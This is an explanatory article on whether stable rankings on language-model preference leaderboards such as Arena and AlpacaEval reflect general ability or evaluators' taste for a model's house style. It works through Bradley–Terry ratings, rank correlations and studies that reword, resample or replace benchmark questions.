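# When Model Rankings Stay the Same After the Questions Change: General Ability or House Style?

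## What is a preference leaderboard, and what does it mean for its ranking not to change?

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by how much people, or other models, prefer their answers. On a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, a program checks each answer against an answer key. Nobody can write such a key for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as a cover letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon, so an evaluator has to read the answers and decide which is better. The evaluator may be a human voter, an LLM judge (a language model instructed to score or compare other models' answers), or a reward model (a model that developers train on past preferences to give answers numerical scores).

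Some of these leaderboards' rankings hardly change when someone replaces all the questions. Such a prompt-invariant ranking might mean that the higher-ranked models are better at almost everything, or that the evaluator prefers the way they write and pays little attention to the question.

### From a question to a verdict

The best-known preference leaderboard belongs to Arena, a public website that began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any question. The site picks two models, sends them the question and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting before voting if the first answers aren't enough to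 decide. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not count. The designers asked for comparisons rather than scores because they thought it would be hard to get so many different people to score answers consistently.

Users supply all the questions on Arena (2026), so the question set keeps changing. On 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes.

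Since May 2026, the ratings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which Arena converts into comparisons between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. Votes don't record the reasons for a preference, which can be as trivial as an answer's position on the screen.

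Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers who want quick results often use an LLM judge instead. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular system of this kind. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer a fixed list of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline's is 50% by construction.

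To get harder questions, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each one for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, then discarded the low scorers and kept 500, two from each of 250 topics. In the resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge first writes its own answer to each question. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, and repeats the comparison with the answers in swapped positions. This makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

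Arena also trains a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes and uses it to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted.

### From verdicts to ratings

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each competitor a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

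P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score rises above B's. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that would have made the actual votes most likely.

Chatbot Arena started out with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, which updates the ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. Most language models stay the same once their makers release them, so LMSYS, in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, where the order of the votes makes no difference. (LMSYS was the research group then running the site. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.)

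The numbers on the site still look like chess ratings, a rescaling that LMArena, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, calls "purely cosmetic". Chess ratings use powers of ten and a divisor of 400, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. For a gap of 100 points this comes to 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 1 / 1.562, which is about 64%. The higher-rated model wins roughly 64 contests in 100. At 200 points it wins 76.

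The gaps at the top of the table are far smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. With that lead, Carbon should beat Argon 51 times in 100. The model in fifteenth place, with 1,493 points, should still beat Carbon about 45 times in 100.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. Fang and colleagues point out that it cannot represent circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. More importantly here, the formula doesn't include the question, so the predicted win rate between two models is the same whether the visitor wants a proof or a poem. If one model is excellent at proofs but weak at poems, its rating will depend on how many of each the voters requested, and a new set of questions could change it a lot. A ranking that stays the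 same under new questions therefore suggests that such specialities are small, that they average out, or that the evaluator isn't responding to them.

Ratings also carry sampling error because they rest on a finite number of votes. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. Among ten ratings that LMArena published in *Arena-Rank*, based on votes it had released in July 2025, Grok 4 ranked third with 1,093 points and a 95% confidence interval of 1,078 to 1,108. By Arena's rule, it could have belonged anywhere from second to eighth among those ten, so a move from third to sixth on new questions would have been weak evidence of a real change.

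### Putting a number on "hardly changed"

Researchers usually measure how similar two rankings are with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Values near 0 mean the rankings have little relation. Spearman's rho depends on how many places each model moves, while Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of models switch order.

Suppose five models answer one set of questions and then a completely new set.

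| Model | Rank on first set | Rank on second set | Places moved (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). The squares add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five models make ten pairs. Nine keep their order and one, A and B, flips, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

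The model in first place has changed, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.9 very stable. That is the only change that matters to a company that advertises its first place.

The same change in ranking lowers rho less in a longer list. If the fifth of 20 models jumps to first and the four above it each drop one place, rho is still about 0.985. In a list of five, the same jump gives a rho of exactly 0. Rho also depends on how widely the models vary in quality. Arena's table runs from the newest Gemini models down to small open models from 2023, and almost any evaluator, however shallow, could separate those two groups. A high correlation across the whole table may therefore be of little use to a buyer choosing between the top three.

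How closely two rankings appear to match also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 20 models on Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena and found a Spearman correlation of 0.932 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. A Kendall correlation of 0.80 means that about 19 of the 190 possible pairs of models were in opposite order on the two leaderboards. Li and colleagues call such correlations "a coarse signal" because neither reflects how far apart two models are. They propose a stricter measure that scores a pair of models 1 if both leaderboards show a confident difference with the same winner, −1 if both show a confident difference with opposite winners, and 0 if either shows no confident difference.

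### Reliability, validity and house style

A high correlation between question sets is evidence of reliability, which means getting the same result again. Validity means measuring what one intends to measure. A history teacher who unknowingly marked essays by their handwriting would put the neat writers top in autumn, when the topic is the French Revolution, and again in spring, when it is the Cold War. The marks would be reliable, but they would be valid as a measure of handwriting, not of history.

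So validity depends on what the leaderboard is for. In their ICML paper on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. By that standard, a pleasant manner is part of what makes a model good, and voting for it is not a mistake. But many readers want to know something else, such as which model is most likely to get a tax question right, and the same vote may mislead them. Li and colleagues set two requirements for a benchmark. It must separate models with confidence, which is close to reliability, and it must agree with human preference, which is validity only for someone who wants to measure human preference.

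House style is the wording, length, layout and tone that a model repeats from one question to the next. For example, a model might open every reply by complimenting the question, arrange its points under bold headings and close with an offer of further help, whether the question is about mortgage rates or a dying cat.

Content-blind scoring depends on how an answer is written and hardly at all on whether it answers the question. Say someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and the reply is a tidy, confident guide to pruning roses. A judge that gives this reply eight out of ten, the same score it would give good advice about the carpet, is scoring content-blind. A preference for style is milder, because a judge can prefer neat headings and still give the rose guide a zero.

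### Two explanations of a ranking that does not change

One explanation for an unchanged ranking is general ability. Nearly every request draws on the same skills, such as working out what the person wants, knowing the relevant facts and reasoning correctly. A model with more of these skills will beat a weaker one on both mortgages and poems, so any broad set of questions puts the models in about the same order. The leaderboards' own data support this explanation. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' questions to Chatbot Arena were diverse enough to tell models apart and that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Li and colleagues looked at three pairs of models and found that the gap in win rate widened as the questions scored higher for quality, as one would expect if skill decided the contests. If this explanation is right, an unchanged ranking is good news because the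 result does not depend on the particular questions chosen.

The other explanation is house style. A model writes in much the same manner whatever anyone asks, and evaluators have steady tastes. If voters or judges like long, confident, well-organised answers, the models that habitually write them will win on both the first set of questions and the second. The ranking would be just as steady even if the evaluator ignored content entirely. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters "may focus on surface features" at the expense of things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Tatsu Lab's guide to *AlpacaEval* gives a similar warning about automatic evaluators, and Arena offers a style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates ratings as if the compared answers had equal length and formatting. If this explanation is right, a stable ranking would be little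 evidence of which models answer questions well.

A ranking could also reflect a mixture of ability and manner, and the proportions could differ between leaderboards. A 100-point lead might come entirely from ability, entirely from manner, or from both, with 60 points from one and 40 from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same 64% expected win rate in each case.

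## How much do rankings move when the questions are reworded, resampled or replaced?

Researchers have reworded benchmark questions, kept only a random subset of them, or replaced them all. Most have used benchmarks with an answer key, where a pleasant manner doesn't raise a model's score. Rankings on those benchmarks usually change little if the new questions resemble the old ones. In Chatbot Arena votes, however, some models do much better on one kind of question than on another, so changing the mix of questions can change the rankings.

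### Rewording

Language models have a reputation for being sensitive to small changes in wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give an extreme example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Labelling the answer options with numbers such as "(1)" instead of letters such as "A:" completely reversed the ranking of four open models. They suspected that the marking caused this. A program that accepts only one exact form of answer will mark a correct reply wrong if the model phrases it differently, and new instructions can easily change a model's phrasing.

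Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for the answer, but kept the underlying question the same. They tested seven models on six benchmarks using these templates. For each of the 66 pairs of templates, they computed Spearman's rho between the two resulting rankings. The average over all pairs measures how stable the rankings are when the prompts are reworded.

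They marked the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, ignoring its written reply. The other method gave the question, the correct answer and the model's reply to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they used the rigid method only for the four open models.

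| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers rho from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.92 would result if 40% of the template pairs differed by one such swap and the rest agreed exactly. Rigid scoring had made the models look far more erratic. Under it, the accuracy of Gemma-2, one of the four, ranged from 90% down to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. With the judge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates.

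ARC-Challenge is the most favourable case, though. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the average for the four open models only to 0.50, so their order still changed a lot with the wording. The figure rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because they are much stronger. On ARC-Challenge the open models scored between 83% and 90% and the commercial ones between 94% and 96%. Rewording is unlikely to move an open model past a commercial one, and 12 of the 21 pairs contain one of each.

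Rankings can be this stable without an LLM judge. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues also used a checker that simplifies algebraic expressions and recognises equivalent ones. The average correlation was 0.96 with either method. The marking method only has to recognise a correct answer, whatever its form.

The judge in this experiment had a much easier task than judges on preference leaderboards, because it was given the correct answer and had no reason to consider how appealing a reply was. The results therefore show which models get more answers right, but not whether rewording the questions changes which models an evaluator prefers.

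A ranking can also stay steady while many of a model's results on individual questions change. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so on about a quarter of the questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording. The total scores varied little, so most of these changes must have cancelled out.

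Wording also matters less than subject. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared the two using 15 models' results on MMLU. The data covered 100 different wordings and 57 subjects, with 100 questions taken from each subject. For each model, they counted how many others were reliably better and how many were reliably worse, which gives the range of ranks the model could hold.

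Whether a gap between two models counts as reliable depends on whether the wordings or the subjects change. Neuhof and Benjamini first treated the wordings as a sample, to test whether the order would hold under new wordings. Then they treated the subjects as a sample, to test whether it would hold on new subjects. The average gap between two models is the same in both calculations, but the spread around it differs. The gaps varied so little across wordings that the models separated clearly. They varied much more across subjects, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The smaller number of subjects doesn't explain the difference, because the models still separated clearly when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 wordings.

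They found the same pattern within single subjects, where the choice of questions mattered more than the wording. Some subjects also separated the models better than others. The models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were statistically tied in virology, so a ranking based on virology questions alone would be mostly luck, however carefully worded the questions were.

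### Resampling

A larger change is to ask only some of the questions. Developers do this to save money, since running a large benchmark in full can be expensive, and they want to know how well a subset can replace the full benchmark. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested this on 70 benchmarks, most of them with up to 20 test models. They ranked the models on between 2% and 50% of the questions and compared the result with the ranking from the full benchmark.

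Picking the questions at random worked well. These are the average Spearman correlations between the random subset and the full set:

| Type of benchmark | 5% of questions | 20% of questions | 50% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (44 benchmarks) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Images and text (16) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Agent tasks (10) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Averaged over random sampling and three more elaborate methods, the correlation was 0.930 with 20% of the questions and 0.969 with 50%. One of the elaborate methods, the paper's own BestRand, runs five "probe" models on a pool of questions, draws 128 random subsets from that pool, and keeps the subset on which the probe models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. On text benchmarks at 20%, BestRand reached a correlation of 0.942 and plain random sampling 0.941, so the extra work made almost no difference to the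 ranking.

BestRand did make the scores more accurate, reducing the average error on the same benchmarks from 2.11 percentage points to 1.73. The paper's theory explains how scores can improve while ranks stay the same. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. BestRand reduces this shared error, but the error doesn't affect which model ranks higher.

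Suppose that sampling gives each model's score an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error in the gap between their scores then has variance 2v(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.8, this is 0.4v, less than half the variance of either score. Resampling the questions is therefore unlikely to change the order of two models that succeed and fail on the same questions, provided there is a real gap between them.

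Rankings on some benchmarks are less stable than the averages suggest. On GPQA, which has 546 questions in this experiment, a random 20% of the questions (about 109) gives a correlation of only 0.72, and 5% gives 0.43. The number of questions alone doesn't determine how stable a ranking is, since 5% of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is only about 41 questions but gives a correlation of 0.93.

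A bigger problem is that these figures overstate how well two separate question sets would agree. Ling and colleagues compared each subset with the full set it came from, so the subset's questions counted on both sides. That comparison makes sense if the aim is to approximate the full benchmark with fewer questions.

If a model gets 60% on one half of a benchmark and 70% on the other, its full score is 65%. Each half is 5 points from the full score, but the halves are 10 points from each other. The gap between two equal halves is always twice the gap between either half and the whole. The ratio is a little lower for smaller subsets. Two separate random fifths will typically differ from each other by about 1.6 times as much as either differs from the full set.

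One can estimate what this does to the correlations. If the models' scores on two halves have a correlation of r, and both halves spread the models out equally, then either half correlates with the whole at

√((1 + r)/2)

Even if the two halves were uncorrelated (r = 0), each would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the full set. By the same formula, the 0.98 correlation between random halves and the full set on text benchmarks implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the two halves. This conversion is rough because the formula is for scores, not ranks. The correlation is still high, but it allows noticeably more reshuffling than 0.98 would.

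Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on which questions happened to be drawn, but not how it would change if someone else wrote the questions. Even two separate halves of a question set would have the same authors, topics and format.

### Replacement

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, did have someone else write the questions, namely other language models. They started with 12 existing question-answering datasets, in which each human-written question comes with a passage of text that contains the answer. From each dataset they took 100 passages. A language model read each passage, picked out topics and wrote a new question and answer about each topic. Majurski and Matuszek then gave 13 models both the new questions and the human ones, without the passages, and marked the replies against the known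 answers. (They had first edited the human questions slightly so that they made sense on their own.)

When five models wrote multiple-choice questions as a group, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the ranking on human questions. The correlation was only 0.61 for open-ended questions, where the tested model writes its own answer and an LLM compares it with the correct one. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.91 means that a model typically moves between one and two places, and 0.61 means that it typically moves more than three.

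The correlation with the human-written questions depended heavily on which model wrote the new ones. It was 0.92 for multiple-choice questions by Llama-4 Maverick, but only 0.25 for those by the small Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long and detailed questions that nearly every model got nearly all of them right, and the correlation was 0.75. A new set of questions can't reproduce an old ranking if the questions are so easy that the models score about the same, or if many of the answers marked correct are wrong.

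Majurski and Matuszek also rebuilt part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from open textbooks in six subjects. The new questions shared a subject with the originals but not their specific topics, and the correlation was still 0.83. Of the 120 new questions they checked by hand, 111 were sound and had a correct answer. Faulty questions may explain some of the disagreement with the original ranking.

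Majurski and Matuszek changed the topic most drastically when they compared the models on questions about two unrelated academic papers, a review of robotic prosthetic hands and a survey of how benchmark questions leak into training data. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. That is about as stable as one could expect a ranking to be when the questions change, and the responses were marked against known answers. They take the ranking to reflect the models' overall capability.

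But the order of the models depended on the question format. On the multiple-choice questions, the Gemma-3 models were in the middle of the table for both papers. On the open-ended questions, the two larger Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, beat every other model, which Majurski and Matuszek found surprising. Changing the topic, by contrast, barely changed the order. The open-ended ranking was the more stable of the two, and it most needs an explanation.

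Replacement worked much worse in *EVALBUILDER*, where Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software problems that a model has to fix in the original code. The second, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Five agents each had up to 16 hours per benchmark to write about 50 new tasks and a program to mark them.

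The agents could see the scores that seven models had earned on the original benchmark, read records of those models at work, and keep revising their tasks to reproduce the original ranking. Zhu and colleagues then collected fresh answers from the seven models and from three more that the agents had not seen. Across the ten substitute benchmarks, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking ranged from −0.19 to 0.59 and averaged 0.16. Five of the ten put fewer than half of the model pairs in the same order as the original.

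Some substitutes had adapted to the models the agents could see. The one that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among the seven visible models, but only 14% of the pairs that included at least one hidden model.

These results don't show that the ranking depended on the exact questions in the original benchmarks, because the substitutes also changed the kind of task and the marking. Each substitute task was a single prompt with a single response, whereas the originals require a model to work through many steps in a real computing environment. The ten models were also all strong, and on six of the ten substitutes the spread of their scores was less than half the original. With about 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a model's score by 7 percentage points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

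Unlike those two experiments, the comparison between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena involves a preference leaderboard. But the two question sets are not fully independent, because both came from Chatbot Arena's visitors. The evaluator also changes, from human voters to an LLM judge. The correlation of 0.932 between the two rankings suggests that neither change matters much when the models range from weak to strong, but it doesn't show whether the voters and the judge agree about quality or just prefer the same style.

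A cleaner test would replace every question on a preference leaderboard while keeping the same models and evaluator. Chatbot Arena's votes allow a similar test, because researchers can sort them by type of question and compare the resulting rankings.

### Different kinds of question

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. They had a language model write a short description of each question's topic, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and arranged the clusters into 53 categories, partly by hand. Then they ranked the models by win rate within each category and compared each ranking with the overall one.

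Rankings in the most typical categories, such as home maintenance and applied engineering, had Spearman correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.76 for simple queries and quick facts, 0.70 for web front ends (the parts of a website that users see) and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A buyer using the overall ranking to choose a model for spreadsheets would have missed some of the best candidates.

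Some of this variation is noise. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 70 decided contests in each category, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Even if each model were equally strong relative to its rivals in every category, the category rankings would not exactly match the overall one. But the overall ranking includes each category's votes, which raises the correlations slightly.

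Noise can't explain the largest shifts. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the mathematical answers, and minimax-m1 came fourth in accuracy. So it was good at mathematics, but its accuracy alone would not have put it first. The researchers suggest that voters also liked its mix of concise answers, clear structure and worked steps.

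The data also contain more than 1,000 conversations in which the visitor typed only a greeting, such as "hi there". A reply to a greeting can hardly be right or wrong, and Jung and colleagues say the replies were often nearly identical. Voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with about 73% across all questions. Random choices would add noise without favouring any model, but a consistent preference for a certain kind of greeting would reward house style almost exclusively.

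Another way to study the same votes is to put the question back into the Bradley–Terry formula, which normally leaves it out. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for ten models from the same collection. Arena attaches tags to the questions, such as "code", "math" or "creative writing". In their version, model i's score on a question is

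score_i = b_i + (the sum of model i's adjustments for the tags on that question)

where b_i is a base score that applies to every question. The gap between two models can now differ between a coding question and a poem.

These are the places their model predicts for questions with a single tag. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Creative writing |
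|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 6 (1–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 4 (1–7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 5 (1–8) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 5 (1–8) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 2 (1–6) |
| o3 | 6 (4–9) | 7 (2–10) | 7 (2–10) |
| Mistral Small | 7 (4–9) | 6 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Gemma-3 | 8 (4–9) | 10 (7–10) | 3 (1–7) |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 9 (6–10) | 8 (5–10) | 8 (5–10) |
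| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 9 (6–10) |

The Spearman correlation is 0.87 between the code and mathematics columns, 0.52 between code and creative writing, and 0.35 between mathematics and creative writing. Gemma-3 ranks last in mathematics but third in creative writing. However, most of the intervals are so wide that many of these differences in rank could be due to chance.

The clearest differences appear when several tags occur together, as they do in many real questions. Avelar Menendez and colleagues predict that Qwen-Max ranks second on complex coding tasks, with an interval from first to third, but ninth on creative tasks, with an interval from fourth to tenth. Grok 4 goes from last on the coding tasks to first on the creative ones, and each interval contains only one place. These predictions come from a model that adds up the effects of separate tags, so it will miss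 any unusual effect that two tags have in combination.

ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stay in the top five for all ten tags, and Llama-4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro never rise above seventh. So even a big change in the kind of question would probably leave some models near the top and others near the bottom, while the specialists can move to almost any rank.

The simplest version of the house-style explanation predicts the same order for code as for stories, apart from noise, so these reversals count against it. The voters must be responding to something that changes with the kind of question, though it need not be correctness. People may want brief answers about code and vivid ones in fiction, and a model's usual style may suit only one of these. The people who ask for code are also probably not the same people who ask for stories, so the voters' tastes may differ too.

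An overall ranking can hold steady despite all this because the mix of questions stays roughly the same. About 30% of the questions that Jung and colleagues studied were about programming and software. If model P beat model Q in 60% of contests on those questions and 45% of contests on the rest, it would win 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%, overall, and Q would rank just above it. If every question were replaced but software stayed at 30%, Q would still be expected to rank higher. If software's share rose to 40%, P would win 51% and rank above Q.

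## Would rankings stay the same even if style counted for nothing?

Averaging over many questions can make a ranking stable whatever the evaluator rewards, whether correct answers or tidy headings. A model's score on one question depends heavily on luck, but over 500 questions most of the luck cancels out, and the average mostly reflects what the evaluator consistently rewards in that model's answers.

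### What averaging does

A simple way to write an evaluator's score for model i on question q is

score_iq = d_q + A_i + S_i + e_iq

Here d_q is how easy it is for any model to score highly on question q, A_i is model i's ability, and S_i is how much the evaluator adds or subtracts for the model's house style. The last term, e_iq, covers everything specific to model i on question q. Part of it is model-by-question interaction, where particular models do unusually well or badly on particular questions. The rest is noise, such as a judge giving the same answer a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next.

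A model's ability, A_i, and its style reward, S_i, both persist across questions, so its average score always includes their sum, M_i = A_i + S_i.

Now suppose the models answer two separate sets of n questions. On each set, model i's average is M_i, plus the average easiness of the questions, plus the average of n leftover terms. The easiness is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Let V_M be the variance of M_i between models and V_I the variance of the leftover terms. Averaging n independent terms divides their variance by n, so the models' averages on either set have a variance of V_M + V_I/n. The two averages share only M_i, so their covariance is V_M. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the expected correlation between the two sets:

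V_M / (V_M + V_I / n)

If V_M = 1 and V_I = 25, the leftover on a single question has a standard deviation of 5, five times the standard deviation between the models. The last column below assumes scores follow a bell curve.

| Questions in each set (n) | Expected correlation | Pairs of models in the same order on both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 80% |
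| 500 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 95% |

With one question, the second ranking is almost unrelated to the first. With 500 questions, most people would call the ranking prompt-invariant, even though the evaluator and the models haven't changed.

The correlations in the table don't depend on how V_M divides between ability and style. If the two are unrelated, V_M is the variance of ability plus the variance of style reward. Ability could supply all, half or none of V_M, and the correlation at 500 questions would still be 0.95. Adding more questions brings the correlation closer to 1 but doesn't reveal how V_M divides.

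The formula assumes that the leftover terms on different questions are independent, which isn't quite true. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines which questions each family of related models answers better or worse than expected. When the researchers compared two groups of models with no owner in common, these patterns partly matched, with a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.59 depending on the benchmark. So some of the interaction is a lasting trait of the family.

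Lasting traits make a ranking look more stable if the new questions resemble the old ones. A model that is unusually good at spreadsheets has an advantage on every spreadsheet question, and it keeps that full advantage if the new set has as many of those questions as the old one. In the formula, the advantage then belongs in V_M, not V_I. If the new set has no spreadsheet questions, the model loses the advantage and drops in the ranking. So a ranking can stay the same when every question is replaced and still change when the mix of topics changes, as it did in the Chatbot Arena votes.

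### Why a wide range of models helps

V_M is large when the models differ a lot. Doubling the standard deviation between them raises V_M from 1 to 4, which raises the correlation at 25 questions from 0.50 to 0.80. Models at the top of a leaderboard differ less. If their V_M is only 0.1, 500 questions give a correlation of 0.67, and it takes 5,000 to get back to 0.95.

Two nearly equal models can easily swap places even when the overall correlation is 0.95. If their values of M differ by 0.1, a set of 500 questions puts the better one ahead only 62% of the time, and two separate sets agree on their order 53% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, shows more generally that the disagreement between two independent benchmarks' rankings shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow. In the long run, the rate depends only on the pair of models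 that is hardest to tell apart.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives an example of a narrow range. It tested models on four benchmarks, each with four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). For the five models with complete results, underlying scores had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The estimated reliability, which plays the same role as the correlation above, was 0.25. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so five models were too few to show whether the ranking was reliable.

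### Measured values for LLM judges

The values V_M = 1 and V_I = 25 are invented. Anand (2026) estimated the real ones in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgments of 14 models, each under three prompt configurations, for a total of 42 "systems". Nine LLM judges scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench (an older chatbot benchmark) and a fourth set that Anand selected because its questions separated systems well.

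Anand splits the lasting differences between systems into two parts. One is the part on which the judges agree. The other is specific to a judge, for example when one judge consistently scores a system higher than its colleagues do. If a single judge marks both question sets, both parts carry over, so both belong in V_M. Anand's estimates then imply these values for one judge and 30 questions:

| Source of questions | Correlation between two sets of 30 | Share of V_M specific to the judge |
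|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.77 | 40% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.77 | 29% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 21% |

V_I is about nine times V_M for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and about twice V_M for Arena-Hard. These ratios are much lower than 25, which favors stable rankings. With all 805 AlpacaEval questions, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.99. A benchmark of that size should therefore produce almost the same ranking when the questions change, whether its judge assesses answers well or superficially.

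The last column shows that part of this stability is unrelated to any quality that other judges can see. On MT-Bench, 40% of the lasting differences that a typical judge found between systems were specific to that judge. Anand's main point is that more questions would never remove these differences. The judge might score a certain writing style higher, or miss a certain kind of mistake.

The 40% isn't the share due to style, because if all nine judges like long answers, that preference counts as agreement and falls in the other 60%. The 40% is also high because the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, it falls to 20%. When judges compared two answers directly, as most preference leaderboards do, instead of scoring them one at a time, it fell to about 1%, though Anand tested only 11 systems that way. Direct comparison seems to remove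 most of the disagreement between judges, but it can't remove a preference they share.

Across the 42 systems, lasting differences that the judges agreed on made up between 4% and 19% of all the variation in scores. When Anand narrowed the range to ten current frontier models, the figure fell as expected, to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four question sets.

### New questions with an answer key

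When a benchmark is graded against an answer key, the style term S_i is close to zero and V_M comes almost entirely from ability. If rankings on these benchmarks also stay the same when the questions change, then ability alone is enough to make a ranking stable.

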